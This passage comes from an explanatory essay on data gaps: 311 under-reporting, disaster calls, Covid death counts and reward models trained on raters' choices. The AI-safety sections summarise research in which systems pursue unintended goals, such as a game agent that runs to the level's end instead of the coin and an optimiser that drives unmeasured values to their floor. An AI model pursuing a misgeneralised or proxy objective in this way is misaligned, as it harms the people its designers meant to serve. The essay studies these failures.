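
For people who did visit, one existing model worked well, with an AUC of 0.86 for suicides and 0.81 for attempts, even though American Indian and Alaska Native patients had made only about 1% of the visits in its original test data. A second model had an AUC of 0.68 for attempts. The clinic's existing screening had identified none of the people who died. But to catch 70% of the visits before a suicide with the better model, staff would have had to assess about 1,600 flagged visits for each such visit they found.

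Contact with the health service looked more common before suicide attempts, 280 of 388 of which followed a usable visit in the previous 90 days. But Haroz and colleagues identified attempts from medical records, so they could count only those the service had recorded. Their figures for deaths also exclude anyone who had not used the service between 2017 and 2021. Including those people would raise the share of suicides that the model could not have flagged above one half.

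## Crisis response and people who do not call for help

After a flood or storm, responders learn much of what they know about damage from emergency calls, city hotlines, social media posts and phone location data. Most of these records exist only because someone decided to report something. Location data doesn't require that decision, but the phone must be charged and within reach of a working mast. An area that sends nothing may be undamaged, or so badly damaged that nobody there can get a message out.

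### Equal calls, unequal need

The expected number of reports from a place follows a simple formula:

reports = need × chance of reporting.

Suppose a flood hits two neighbourhoods, and people in Northside are twice as likely to call for help as people in Southside.

| | Flooded homes | Share that call | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Southside | 200 | 30% | 60 |

A dispatcher who sees 60 calls each from Northside and Southside will send the same number of crews to both, although Southside has twice as many flooded homes. If the crews visit only the addresses that called, they can reach at most 60% of the flooded homes in Northside and 30% in Southside.

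A dispatcher who knew the chance that a flooded home would call could divide the number of calls by it to recover the true number of flooded homes. But an error in that chance distorts the result more where a smaller share of flooded homes call. If the dispatcher's estimate of the chance is five percentage points too high, Northside appears to have 92 flooded homes instead of 100, and Southside 171 instead of 200. In a third neighbourhood, where only 10% of 600 flooded homes call, the dispatcher would miss 200 homes because of the same error. The method fails where nobody can call, because there are no calls to divide. Even with a perfect correction, the dispatcher would know only how many homes need help, not which ones.

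Disasters make this worse. A storm that floods more homes may also cut the power and bring down phone masts, so calls can fall as need rises.

### Tweets during Hurricane Sandy

Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US east coast in October 2012, gave researchers an early chance to compare online activity with damage. People posted more than 20 million tweets about it between 27 October and 1 November. The largest number came from Manhattan, where many people had smartphones and used Twitter. *The Hidden Biases in Big Data* (Crawford, 2013) warned that this could create the illusion that Manhattan was the centre of the disaster. *Mapping the data shadows of Hurricane Sandy* (Shelton et al., 2014) examined where the tweets came from and concluded that places on the edge of the metropolitan area, such as Staten Island, were more likely to be overlooked.

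Anderson, Kogan and colleagues (2016) studied Far Rockaway, a poor, badly hit neighbourhood exposed to the sea. They searched the tweets for residents who had described the storm in detail, and found 41. Some felt that the media, the city government and the relief effort had abandoned them. The tweets don't show how many of their neighbours needed help and posted nothing. Because relief workers had other sources of information, the tweets also don't show whether they neglected Far Rockaway because it was quiet online.

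### Boston's pothole app

Boston repairs more than 19,000 potholes a year, and in 2012 it launched an app, Street Bump, to help find them. A driver put an iPhone on the dashboard or in a cup holder, and the phone's motion sensor recorded each jolt and its location. A street could enter the data only if someone with an iPhone and a car drove down it with the app running, but the City of Boston's *Street Bump* page explains the idea by saying that "everybody has a smartphone".

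Writers on data bias often use the pothole app Street Bump as an example, and Tucker describes the city's use of its own staff as a precaution against this gap. *Exploiting Big Data from Mobile Device Sensor-Based Apps* (O'Leary, 2013), which includes interviews with two of the officials involved, describes a less deliberate choice. The city was still testing the app, so it used only its employees' data while it learned to handle the volume of data and improve accuracy. This avoided the bias for the time being, but the city expected to start using residents' data once the app worked better. Street Bump therefore shows that people foresaw the risk, but it is not evidence that potholes in poor districts went unrepaired.

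In the early data, only about 10% of the bumps the app identified were real potholes, and better filtering raised that to between 30% and 40%. When one user drove the same 3.5 miles in two cars, the app found 50 potholes from the four-wheel drive and one from the Jaguar. The app can therefore miss potholes because a car rides smoothly, as well as because a driver has no phone.

Residents complained mostly about potholes and rarely mentioned sunken manhole covers, but the app detected the covers four times as often as potholes. The city worked with utility companies to fix 1,250 of the worst. Automatic signals can therefore fill some of the gaps left by complaints, at least on streets where someone collects the signals.

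### Using repeat calls to estimate reporting rates

New Yorkers report fallen trees and similar problems through a service called 311. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Zhi Liu, Uma Bhandaram and Nikhil Garg prove that a count of reported problems can't show whether a quiet neighbourhood has few problems or few callers. In their simplest model, problems arise at a rate of Λ a day, residents report each open problem at a rate of λ a day, and each problem stays open for T days. The chance that anyone reports it is 1 − e^(−λT), so the city learns of

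Λ × (1 − e^(−λT))

problems a day, averaged over the different values of T. A large Λ with a small λ can give the same figure as a small Λ with a large λ.

To separate the two, the researchers count repeat calls about each problem until the city inspects or works on it, or until 100 days have passed. They leave out the first call because every problem in the data has one. The simplest estimate of the reporting rate is

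λ = further calls ÷ total days of waiting.

Suppose residents report 100 fallen branches, which then wait a combined 500 days for inspection and draw 50 more calls. Each branch draws 50 ÷ 500, or 0.1, calls a day, so the average wait for a first call is ten days. If every branch lay in the street for ten days before someone cleared it, the city would never hear about 37% of them.

The team, which included a member of New York's parks department, applied a more detailed version of this method to 223,416 street-tree requests made between mid-2017 and mid-2020. After cleaning, the data covered 81,638 separate incidents. The table gives the estimated average time before anyone reports a problem with an average-sized tree.

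| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or pavement problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Residents of Queens take about twice as long to report the same kind of problem, a gap similar to the one between Northside and Southside. The ratio is similar in every row because the model gives each borough a single multiplier. When the researchers compared smaller areas, reporting was three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens. They repeated the analysis on 949,352 requests from Chicago and again found large differences between neighbourhoods.

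These differences only partly follow wealth and race. In New York, areas one standard deviation higher in their share of white residents reported problems about 6% faster, and areas one standard deviation higher in income reported them about 5% faster. The share of people in poverty was not clearly related to reporting, and areas with more Hispanic residents reported slightly faster. The Bronx reported urgent problems quickly but waited a long time for repairs. For the most dangerous trees, the typical time from problem to repair, including the estimated reporting delay, was within two days in Manhattan and 14 days in Queens.

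Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on 4 August 2020, let the researchers check their estimates. The parks department received 15,266 requests that day instead of the usual 200 or so. Because the storm brought down most of the trees at about the same time, the researchers knew roughly how long each report had taken. They sorted incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, and the groups' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For individual incidents the correlation was only 0.20. The method can therefore help a city decide which neighbourhoods to patrol, but is a poor guide to how long a particular tree has been down.

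### Problems that nobody can report

The storm test used only trees that someone reported within ten days, and the method also leaves out problems that nobody reports. A problem that nobody can report has a reporting rate λ of zero. It never produces a first call, so it adds no calls or waiting days to the estimate.

Suppose a storm brings down 100 trees in one district. Fifty fall on busy streets, and the other 50 block lanes where the phones are dead. The method would estimate the rate λ from the first 50 alone, however many years of data the city had. An official who used that rate to estimate the total would assume that the trees in the lanes were as likely to be reported as the others. If no one in a district calls, the researchers' most detailed model uses information from adjacent districts, which may have had working phones.

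A milder version of the problem arises when some incidents are harder to notice than others. Incidents that people notice quickly are more likely to enter the data through a first call, so the estimated reporting rate is too high for the rest. The data also contained little information about many reported incidents. The model estimated that 66% of reported incidents could draw only one report, perhaps because an official had marked the tree as already reported. The estimated delays for those incidents depend on the pattern among the other 34%.

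Liu and colleagues also assume that people report independently, which is reasonable for a tree on a public street. They removed repeat calls by the same person where they could identify them. They warn that the method does not suit private problems such as bed bugs in a flat, because few people see them and those who do are likely to discuss them. They suggest that it could work for emergencies with several independent witnesses, such as a crash on a main road. A person trapped alone at home has no witnesses, so there may be one call or none.

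Reports from nearby streets can also help identify flooding that nobody reported. Floods usually affect adjoining streets, so a street with no reports probably has flooded basements if people on the streets around it report them. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2024) presents a model that accounts for both this pattern and under-reporting. The model predicted future reports better than other models, and using it to plan inspections gave non-white and lower-income residents a fairer share of them.

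But the model still needs assumptions about how problems spread. Agostini and colleagues acknowledge that without them, nobody can tell an unreported event from one that never happened. Predicting future reports is also an imperfect test, since people who don't report this year may not report next year either. And a group's share of inspections could match its share of the population but still be too small if that group has more problems.

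### No cases, or nobody counting

In late 2020, the health department in Los Angeles County had recorded only 71 deaths from Covid-19 among homeless people. Officials had expected far more, and the Los Angeles Times asked whether the homeless community had "dodged" a catastrophe. *Ghosts in the Data* (Orr, 2025) offers two explanations. Perhaps few homeless people died of Covid because they spent little time indoors and kept apart from others. Or perhaps many did and nobody recorded the cause, since homeless people who died without signs of assault or drug use did not get autopsies.

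The first reading relies on what database designers call the closed-world assumption, which treats anything missing from the records as false, so if nobody recorded a Covid death, there wasn't one. Under the open-world assumption, whatever is missing is unknown. Orr traces this second assumption to SQL, a database language from the 1970s that lets a clerk mark a field as empty instead of entering zero or "no".

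Orr favours the second reading and cites figures for deaths from all causes. In every month of 2020, deaths among homeless people in Los Angeles were 40% to 60% higher than in earlier years. Doctors attributed only 36 of the 1,000 deaths between January and June to Covid. If those 1,000 deaths were 40% to 60% above normal, about 290 to 375 of them were in excess of the normal number.

A count of all deaths is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone diagnosing the virus. But the excess was already there in January, before Covid had spread widely, so something else must explain part of it. Overdoses and growth in the homeless population are possible causes. The lack of autopsies is better evidence that the official count was too low, although it doesn't show by how much.

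To choose between the two readings, an official needs to know how thoroughly anyone looked. If a clinic tests 500 randomly chosen homeless people and finds no cases, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% are infected. If it tests nobody, it also finds no cases, but the infected share could be anything. Readers can tell these situations apart if the health department publishes the number of tests beside the number of cases. Similarly, a flood hotline could publish which areas had working phones.

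### How past help shapes later data

Orr imagines what would have happened if Los Angeles County had trained a model on its records to predict who was at risk from the virus. The model would probably have rated homeless people as low-risk. The county might then have sent them fewer tests, found fewer cases and taken this as proof that the model was right.

The same thing can happen with calls for help. Suppose the city has enough crews to answer 60 calls, and sends them all to Northside because it is nearer the depot. Nobody in Southside gets help, and half of the people who called from there don't call next time. When an identical flood comes, 60 calls come from Northside and 30 from Southside. A dispatcher who goes by the number of calls serves Northside first again, and in the third flood only 15 calls come from Southside. Judging by the records, Northside now appears to have four times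 as much need as Southside, when it really has half as much.

If the city had instead split its crews according to the number of calls, each neighbourhood would have had 30 calls answered and 30 unanswered in the first flood. Both would have made 45 calls in the second, and the counts would have stayed equal. This rule would have stopped the error from growing, but the city would never have learned from it that Southside had twice as many flooded homes.

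The assumption that half of disappointed callers give up is only illustrative, but part of the feedback occurs even if callers do not change their behaviour. *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data* (Boxer, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studies under-reporting in New York, where the city carries out most of its building inspections in response to complaints. Boxer and colleagues point out that an unreported problem is therefore less likely both to enter the data and to be repaired promptly. Inspections also produce data. Unlike the Chicago data, the street-tree records identify repeat calls only for the 63% of requests that the parks department inspected, so even the correction for under-reporting had to rely on places the city had visited.

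Slow responses can also increase the number of reports, because a fallen tree that stays in the road longer gives more people a chance to report it. In Brooklyn, the median wait for an inspection was 8.7 days and each incident drew an average of 1.67 reports, compared with 2.3 days and 1.12 reports in Manhattan. A city that ranked neighbourhoods by total calls could mistake its own delays for greater need or more active residents. Dividing repeat calls by the days of waiting is meant to prevent this.

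To break the cycle, a city has to look in some places where nobody has called. New York's parks department was considering extra patrols in areas with low reporting rates, and giving priority to problems that had probably existed longest instead of those reported first. The city already inspects every street and rates its condition from 1 to 10, whether or not anyone complains. But it reaches each street only about once a year, so a dispatcher can't use these ratings to find the homes that flooded last night.

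## Is leaving people out a failure of specification?

A dispatcher who sends crews exactly where the calls come from will still send too few to Southside, and an aid agency whose model finds every poor phone owner will still miss the half of the poor who don't own one. Both systems do well by their own measure of success but do a bad job of what people wanted from them. AI safety researchers call a system misspecified when its objective differs from what its designers wanted. If these systems are misspecified, their developers have to change the objective, whereas they could address a shortage of data by collecting more.

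### A narrow and a wide definition

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, define specification as telling a machine-learning system exactly what its designers would like it to do. They treat it as one of three areas of AI safety, alongside robustness and assurance, and distinguish three levels. The ideal specification is what the designers want, the design specification is the objective they build into the system, and the revealed specification is how the system behaves in use. In the village of 1,000 households, the ideal specification is to pay poor families, and the design specification is to match surveyors' labels for a sample of phone owners. The revealed specification is that the system pays 120 poor families with phones and none without.

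Narrowly defined, a specification is just the formula for success, such as a loss or a reward. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) separates the specification, which describes what effects are acceptable, from a "world model", which describes how the system affects the outside world. Under that division, "pay poor families" could be a sound specification, and the missing households would be a fault in the agency's model of the village.

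A specification, broadly defined, also includes the label and the population over which the system averages its errors. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) supports this reading. It lists three main decisions in turning a policy goal into a prediction problem: what to predict, what information to use, and the "prediction universe", the set of cases that need a prediction.

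Rudner and Toner write mostly about formulas, but two of their examples count as misspecification only under the wide definition. In the first, an image classifier learns to make as few mistakes as possible on a given set of pictures, which they call a proxy for classifying any picture correctly. The proxy and the goal use the same formula and differ only in the pictures. The second is an Amazon tool that learned to rate job applicants from the CVs of people the company had already hired, and marked down CVs containing the word "women's". They count this tool as misspecified too, although the fault was in the examples it learned from.

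The wide definition is more useful for the cases in the earlier sections, because a computer can't minimise an average error until someone says whose errors to average. But it can stretch to cover almost any fault, so a failure of specification needs to be distinguished from three other faults.

### Distribution shift, poor measurement and too little data

A system can fail in new situations even when its objective is right. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe systems that learn an unintended goal from a correct specification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game that rewards an agent only for collecting a coin. In training, reaching the coin nearly always meant reaching the end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the end and kept doing so when the coin was elsewhere.

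Anyone who kept scoring that agent would have seen its rewards fall, whereas an evaluator who kept scoring the village's model on phone owners would report a recall of 80% every year. Continued scoring is therefore a practical way to tell the two faults apart, because the system's own measure gets worse after a distribution shift but doesn't change with a coverage gap. By this test, the child-welfare model's scores for 17-year-olds are a case of distribution shift, since the authorities could check which of them later entered a protection programme.

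Poor measurement is a problem with the label. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) distinguish a construct, such as a patient's need for care, from its operationalisation, the measurable quantity that stands in for it. They call a measurement reliable if it stays the same when the construct does, and valid if it captures the construct. A hospital can measure spending reliably even if spending is not a valid measure of illness. Under the wide definition, a wrong label is also a misspecification, because the label is part of what counts as success.

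Even accurate labels from a representative sample can define the wrong target. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) discusses a team that in 1995 was developing models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. One model predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86. Another, trained on the same data, learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying, probably because doctors often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them.

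The doctors wanted to know how likely each patient was to die if everyone got the same care. The records counted deaths correctly, but they could show only what happened under the care each patient received. A hospital that followed the model might have sent patients with asthma home. The data included these patients but not what would have happened to them under the same care as everyone else, much as a lender's records don't show whether a borrower it refused would have repaid.

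Too little data is the most familiar fault and the easiest to fix. If the phone company lost a random tenth of its records, the agency's estimates would become less precise but not biased. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) likewise notes that records missing completely at random do not necessarily introduce bias.

### The argument, and a missing step

The case for calling left-out people a specification failure runs as follows:

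1. The designers mean to serve a population T.
2. The system's measure of success is an average over a different population, S.
3. A measure that ranks policies differently from the intended goal is misspecified.
4. Therefore the system is misspecified.

The conclusion doesn't follow yet, because the policies can rank in the same order in two different populations. True recall, like the overall error in the village, combines a figure for people with records and one for people without, and the data supply only the first. If every policy treats people without records the same way, the second figure is the same for all of them, and ranking by the first gives the right order. Suppose the village's aid agency is choosing between its phone model, a weaker phone model, and home visits that find 70% of the poor whether or not they own a phone. Assume for simplicity that it can pay everyone it finds.

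| Policy | Recall among poor phone owners | Recall among poor without phones | Recall among all the poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| Weaker phone model | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Home visits | 70% | 70% | 70% |

An evaluator with only phone data would correctly prefer the first model to the second, but would wrongly prefer it to home visits. So whether the measure is misspecified depends on the choice it is meant to inform. Phone data were good enough for choosing among Novissi's possible rules, but they could not have shown the harm done by the earlier decision to pay only by phone.

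### Did the institution mean to serve everyone?

The first premise depends on an institution having a settled intention before it looks at its data. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) found otherwise at an American company where one of them worked for six months as a data scientist. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the contact details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. Its managers wanted to improve the quality of these "leads".

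The staff first agreed that a good lead was someone a particular dealer would finance, but few dealers shared their financing decisions. The staff then turned to credit scores, because market research suggested that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan. The company had rough scores for only about a tenth of its leads, so the data scientists tried to predict which of the rest were above 500. Near that threshold their models did little better than chance, and the company halted the project. If it had succeeded, people below 500 might never have reached a dealer, even though dealers had financed some people like them before. The staff had changed their definition of a good lead to fit the available data, without intending to exclude these people.

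If institutions adjust their goals to fit the data in this way, a critic can say that there was never a population T for the system to fail. The best reply is to look for commitments that don't depend on the data, such as a law, a budget or a public promise. Kenya's insurer has to cover informal workers whether or not its formula fits them. An institution with such a commitment can't defend a narrower objective by saying that its analysts gradually got used to it. CarCorp had made no such promise to people with low scores, so the objection largely succeeds in its case.

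A system can harm people its owners never meant to serve. Rudner and Toner note that a well-specified objective can cause harm if its designer is indifferent to that harm. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes the direct goals of whoever operates a system from the goals of society. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) say that a system's objective should also reflect the values of other people it affects. On their view, an institution can't make its system aligned by narrowing its own aims. On Rudner and Toner's view, the fault lies with the institution's aims, and engineers who carry them out faithfully have specified the system correctly.

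### Is it only an estimation problem?

A statistician might say that the agency's objective was always recall among all 300 poor households, and that phone data are a bad way to estimate it. Statisticians often correct unrepresentative samples. If people in remote areas are half as likely as others to answer a survey, an analyst can count each of their answers twice. *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025) describes the general method, which weights each record by how common its traits are in the target population relative to the sample. As the sample grows, this removes the bias, provided the sampled and target populations differ only in traits the analyst has recorded. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) treats selective labels as a kind of missing data and applies similar reasoning to them.

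The objection is sound when the source reaches at least some people of every kind, but it fails for structural zeros, because weighting cannot represent a group that has no records. *Context-Conditioned Generative Models Enable Subnational Refinement of Sparse Humanitarian Surveys* (2026) tested a milder case by training a model on urban households only. Across all the survey's questions, leaving out rural households made no clear difference. On wealth, income, education and living space, where urban and rural households differ, the model's errors grew and its advantage over a simpler method was no longer statistically clear.

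How the agency uses the number also matters. If it treats 80% as a rough estimate, publishes a range and looks for outside data, it has an estimation problem. But if it uses that number to choose its model and reports 80% as its success rate, the number is its objective in practice, even if its staff had a different formula in mind.

### Every sample gets some comparisons wrong

Even a random sample of 100 poor households will sometimes make the worse of two policies look better. If every such mistake counted as misspecification, every trained model would be misspecified and the word would be useless. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", but a developer still needs to know which errors will go away with more data.

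If we estimated the phone model's recall from randomly chosen poor households, the estimate would approach the true 40% as the sample grew, but it would approach 80% if we sampled only poor phone owners. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of measuring someone's height many times with a ruler. The average approaches the true height only if the ruler isn't biased.

The third premise should therefore be that a measure is misspecified if it would still rank the available policies wrongly with unlimited data of the same kind. With that change and the missing step filled in, the argument holds for an institution that has committed itself to serving people its data source can't record and has some other way of reaching them.

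### The same-source test

The amended premise suggests that a developer can test any case by asking whether unlimited data from the same source would remove the error. "The same source" means records collected in the same way, with the same label and the same rules about who is included. If more of this data would remove the error, the problem is too little data; otherwise, the developer has to change something other than the amount.

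| Case | Would more of the same data remove the error? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Poor households without phones | No | They make no calls to record |
| Spending used as a measure of illness | No | The label stays wrong |
| Covid deaths among homeless people who get no autopsy | No | Nobody records the cause |
| Missed deaths among young women in the Robot Laura audit | Yes | More cases would settle the rate |
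| Neighbourhoods that report problems slowly | Yes | Repeat calls reveal the reporting rate |
| Streets where nobody can report | No | There is never a first call |
| Suicide models for small ethnic groups | Partly | More deaths would help, but untreated illness would leave no record |
| Refused borrowers | It depends | Yes only if the lender approved some similar applicants, using nothing outside the file |
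| Thin credit files | It depends | Longer histories would help, but more people with thin files would not |
| Children aged 16 and 17 in the child-welfare model | It depends | The developers left them out of training, but the government has records of them |
| Kenya's health premiums | No | The 43 traits still reveal too little |

In most cases it is clear whether more data from the same source would add the missing people, though the answer can differ for different people missing from one source, as with the city hotlines. The unclear cases depend mainly on what counts as the same source. More data like the child-welfare model's training set would never add a 17-year-old, but the developers could have included 17-year-olds from the government's files at any time. For refused borrowers, the answer depends on why loan officers turned them down, which can't be determined from the lender's file.

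The Kenya case shows that when more data wouldn't fix a problem, the objective doesn't necessarily leave people out. With an unlimited survey, the insurer would know exactly how large each formula's average error is and could rank the formulas correctly by that standard, but individual families would still get wrong premiums. More survey data can't settle whether the insurer should care equally about overcharging a poor family and undercharging a rich one. That question is about the formula for success, so it is about specification even in the narrow sense.

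The test also doesn't measure how much an error matters. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that predicts homelessness in Allegheny County and uses contact with homelessness services as its label. People who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas and never use those services don't count as homeless in the data, and more service records would not add them. But most homeless people there use a shelter at some point, particularly in winter, and the label covers 12 months, which always include a winter. The gap is probably small in Allegheny County and larger in places with warmer winters.

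### What happens to whatever an objective omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about how much harm an incomplete objective can do. They imagine a robot in a world with L attributes that people value, such as clean air or free time. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited. The robot's objective includes only some of the attributes. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.

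Their first result is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its floor. If one of these attributes were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. That would increase its score, so it would not have settled on that state.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal", since people may care little about what the robot gave up. They also prove a second theorem, in which the damage has no limit when the floor is low enough and, for any level of value, the possible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. The second condition roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

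The result also applies to people if we treat each group's welfare as an attribute. Suppose an agency has 100 units of aid to divide between group A, which is in its data, and group B, which is not. If A gets a units and B gets b, the true value is √a + √b, so each extra unit helps a group less than the one before. An agency that can measure only √a will give everything to A, for a true value of √100 + √0 = 10. An even split would yield √50 + √50, or about 14.1.

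A little optimisation can still help. Suppose A starts with 10 units and B with 90, for a true value of 12.6. As the agency moves aid to A, the true value rises to 14.1 at the even split, falls back to 12.6 when A has 90 units, and ends at 10 when A has all 100, while the agency's figure rises throughout. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show a similar rise and fall in an example about recommending online content. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, for any amount of information about what people want, there is an imperfect objective that improves on the present if the agent's abilities are limited enough.

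Group B does badly because it shares a budget with A, so every unit A gets is one B can't have. If a law reserved 50 units for each group, an agency that cared only about A could spend only A's 50, and the true value would again be 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that, with the right choice of objective, any increase in a robot's score also increases the true value if the robot keeps the unmentioned attributes fixed.

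The theorem does not apply to systems that have no such budget, because helping one group uses up nothing that the other needs. A flood warning sent by text costs almost nothing per message, so sending another to group A takes nothing away from group B. People without phones still get no warning, but improving the texts doesn't leave them worse off. A prediction model may even get better for both groups at once if the same patterns hold in each.

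The loss in the aid example is also limited, because B can't receive less than nothing and the square root of zero is zero. If the true value were log a + log b, it would fall without limit as B's share approached zero. The logarithmic formula suits a shared fleet of rescue boats better than a small cash grant, because people who aren't rescued may die.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose that a person review the robot's work at regular intervals and change its objective. They prove that this can guarantee steady improvement if the robot wastes nothing and works slowly enough between reviews. But they assume that the reviewer can see every attribute. An official with only phone data would see A's gains and have no reason to intervene. Reserving part of the budget requires less knowledge, because an agency can set money aside for home visits before it knows whom they will find, though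 it would still have to guess how much to reserve.

### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI system's objective to an employment contract. A complete contract would state what the worker should do and be paid in every possible situation, and economists have long thought that nobody can write one. People can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and some situations can't go into a contract because nobody could observe them or prove them to a court. The omission of poor households without phones fits this last reason best. The agency may know that they exist, but it can't tell from its data whether it has reached them.

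The economists Holmström and Milgrom studied how rewards affect a worker with several duties when the employer can measure only some of them. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may drill pupils for tests and neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, an aid agency that rewards its managers for recall among phone owners gives them a reason to cut home visits, because reaching households without phones doesn't raise that figure. The agency might reach more poor people if it gave less weight to what it can measure.

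Human workers fill gaps in their instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine someone hired to carry boxes across a room, whose contract says nothing about a vase that later appears in the way. The worker walks around it, because law and custom add unwritten terms to the contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. An aid worker with a list of phone owners could likewise report a hungry family that isn't on it, but a payment system won't help that family unless its designers give it a way to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need to draw on outside norms as human workers do.

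The comparison with contracts is weaker for missing people. An employer who loses out from a gap in a contract will usually notice and ask for new terms. The household without a phone is not a party to the agency's instructions, and its loss does not appear in the agency's figures, so renegotiation may never start unless someone outside the system complains.

### Treating the objective as a clue

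Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a system should treat its stated objective as evidence of what the designer wanted, instead of as the final word. Designers write objectives with particular situations in mind. The method assumes that a designer is more likely to choose an objective if it leads to good results in those situations:

P(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in the training situations).

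β measures how good the designer is at writing objectives. The system starts with a range of possible true objectives and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each is, given the objective it received. In the village, if the designer had tested only on phone owners, "pay poor phone owners" and "pay all poor households" would have led to the same payments in those tests. The tests would give no reason to prefer either objective, so a system that reasoned this way would treat both as possible.

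"Inverse Reward Design" tests the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and pictures a map of only dirt and grass. When the robot goes into use, 5% of the map is lava, which the objective does not cover. A robot that takes the objective literally may drive straight through the lava. A robot that uses inverse reward design treats the value of lava as unknown, because the designer's tests gave no information about it, and plans for the worst of the objectives it rates as likely. It entered lava much less often, even when its designers had given it no way to identify lava directly. Both kinds of robot did worse when the objective depended on a terrain classifier trained without any examples of lava.

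The method has weaknesses that matter for people missing from the data. It works well only if something close to the true objective is among the possibilities the system starts with. It also treats designers' mistakes as random, whereas the people missing from welfare and credit data are often poorer than average. And a cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things such as a pot of gold.

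An aid agency deciding whether to pay an unfamiliar family risks wasting money if it pays and leaving people hungry if it refuses, so it isn't obvious which choice is cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their robot's choices depended on what it compared each plan with. Similarly, an agency that compares every option with paying nobody may conclude that refusing unfamiliar families is safe. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will work better than caution alone.

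A system can flag an unfamiliar case only if it receives data about that case. The robot's sensors detect the lava, and the child-welfare model receives a 17-year-old's file, so it could withhold a score and alert a caseworker. But the aid agency's model receives no data from a household without a phone, so it can't flag that household.

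## What reward models learn about people who never gave feedback

Chatbot developers usually learn what makes a good answer from people's choices rather than writing down a formula, so someone who never gives feedback is missing from the objective itself. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores any answer, and then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers.

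### From choices to scores

Most reward models turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a rater chooses A is

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and only the difference between the scores matters. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the recorded choices as well as possible. If many raters compare the same two answers and a share p of them choose A, the best fit is

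r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose students ask a chatbot how to apply to college, and raters compare two answers: a short list of steps and a longer one that also explains how to get the application fee waived. Better-off raters choose the short answer 60% of the time, and poorer raters choose the waiver answer 95% of the time. If 30% of raters are poorer, the short answer wins (0.7 × 60%) + (0.3 × 5%) = 43.5% of comparisons.

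The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores without straying too far from its original behaviour. A setting called β controls how strongly training penalises departures from that behaviour. At the best trade-off, training multiplies the odds of the short answer by e^(score gap/β). The last column of the table assumes that β is 0.1 and that the chatbot originally gave each answer half the time.

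| Poorer raters in the pool | Short answer wins | Score gap (short minus waiver) | Trained chatbot gives the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43.5% | −0.26 | 7% |
| 10% | 54.5% | +0.18 | 86% |
| 0% | 60% | +0.41 | 98% |

When a modest majority of raters prefers one answer, training makes the chatbot give that answer almost every time. With no poorer raters, the chatbot almost never mentions fee waivers, even though the better-off raters chose the answer that mentioned them 40% of the time.

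### Why a minority leaves a trace and an absent group doesn't

The chatbot serves poorer students badly whether they make up 10% of raters or none, but the developer could find this out from the choices only in the first case. Suppose each rater judges two similar pairs of answers. If 10% of raters are poorer students, 32.4% of the pool would choose the short answer both times, compared with 29.7% if all raters were equally unsure and each chose the short answer 54.5% of the time. If 30% are poorer students, the difference is larger, 25.3% against 18.9%. The developer can tell from the extra consistency that raters want different things, but only if it recorded who made each choice.

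With no poorer raters, the pool is uniformly unsure, and 36% choose the short answer twice, exactly as expected from such a pool. The choices would look the same whether poorer students wanted the waiver information badly, felt like everyone else, or didn't exist. Hiring more raters from the same pool would only measure more precisely the 60% rate at which they choose the short answer. So by the same-source test, the objective is misspecified if the developer means to serve poorer students too.

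### Hidden context and the financial-aid example

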